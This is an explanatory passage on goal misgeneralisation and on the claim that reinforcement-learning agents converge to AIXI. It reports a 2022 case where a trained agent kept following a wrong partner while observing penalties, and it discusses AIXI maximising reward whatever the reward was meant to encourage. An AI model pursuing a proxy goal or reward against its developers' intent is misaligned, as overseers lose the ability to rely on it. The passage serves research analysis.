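Rohin Shah and colleagues described a more striking case in 2022. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training it had a partner that always visited them correctly, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

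Low training loss doesn't rule this out, because "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" led to the same behaviour throughout training. The failures in Li and Teng's theorem occur on tasks that are present but rare in training, so enough extra training on those tasks would reduce the failures. Here, training includes no cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour, and developers can add such cases only if they think of them.

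### Are trained agents converging to AIXI?

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI, believes that long-horizon agents that keep learning by reinforcement converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It said in its founding announcement that this claim still needs to be made more rigorous. It also left open several questions, including how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve and how limited computation affects the preference for simplicity. One of its researchers provisionally takes the more modest position that AIXI is the simplest model that captures the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

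A commenter on the announcement finds it plausible that someone could define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but much less clear that the systems companies build form such a sequence. AIXI maximises reward over its whole history, whatever the reward was meant to encourage. Developers use reward to produce behaviour they want, currently by pretraining a model and then applying reinforcement learning in separate episodes.

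The commenter argues that developers have good reason to keep this method. Episodes make it relatively easy to judge what to reward, and pretraining may make generalisation relatively predictable. Training with longer horizons would have to preserve these advantages. The commenter accepts that episodic training may not be the final stage, but sees little reason to expect it to converge to AIXI.

Elsewhere in the discussion, a member of AIXI Labs calls language models the best known approximation of AIXI. This claim is much better supported for prediction than for action. Minimising log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture in the limit, but the mixture is over the training tasks rather than all programs. The policy an agent converges to depends on how developers train it. Lee and colleagues' network approaches Thompson sampling, which is not Bayes-optimal. Genewein and colleagues report that networks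 trained to maximise total reward have matched the Bayes-optimal policy on simple bandits. However, those networks got their prior from the training tasks and their horizon from the episode length.

The phrase "some version of AIXI" is also too broad to predict much. With a dogmatic prior, even an assistant that never sends a friendly reminder could count as a version of AIXI. The claim would be testable if it specified which prior training produces and over what horizon the agent maximises reward. The commenter's objection seems right for current systems, but it would be much weaker if developers began training agents on one continuous stream of experience with distant rewards.
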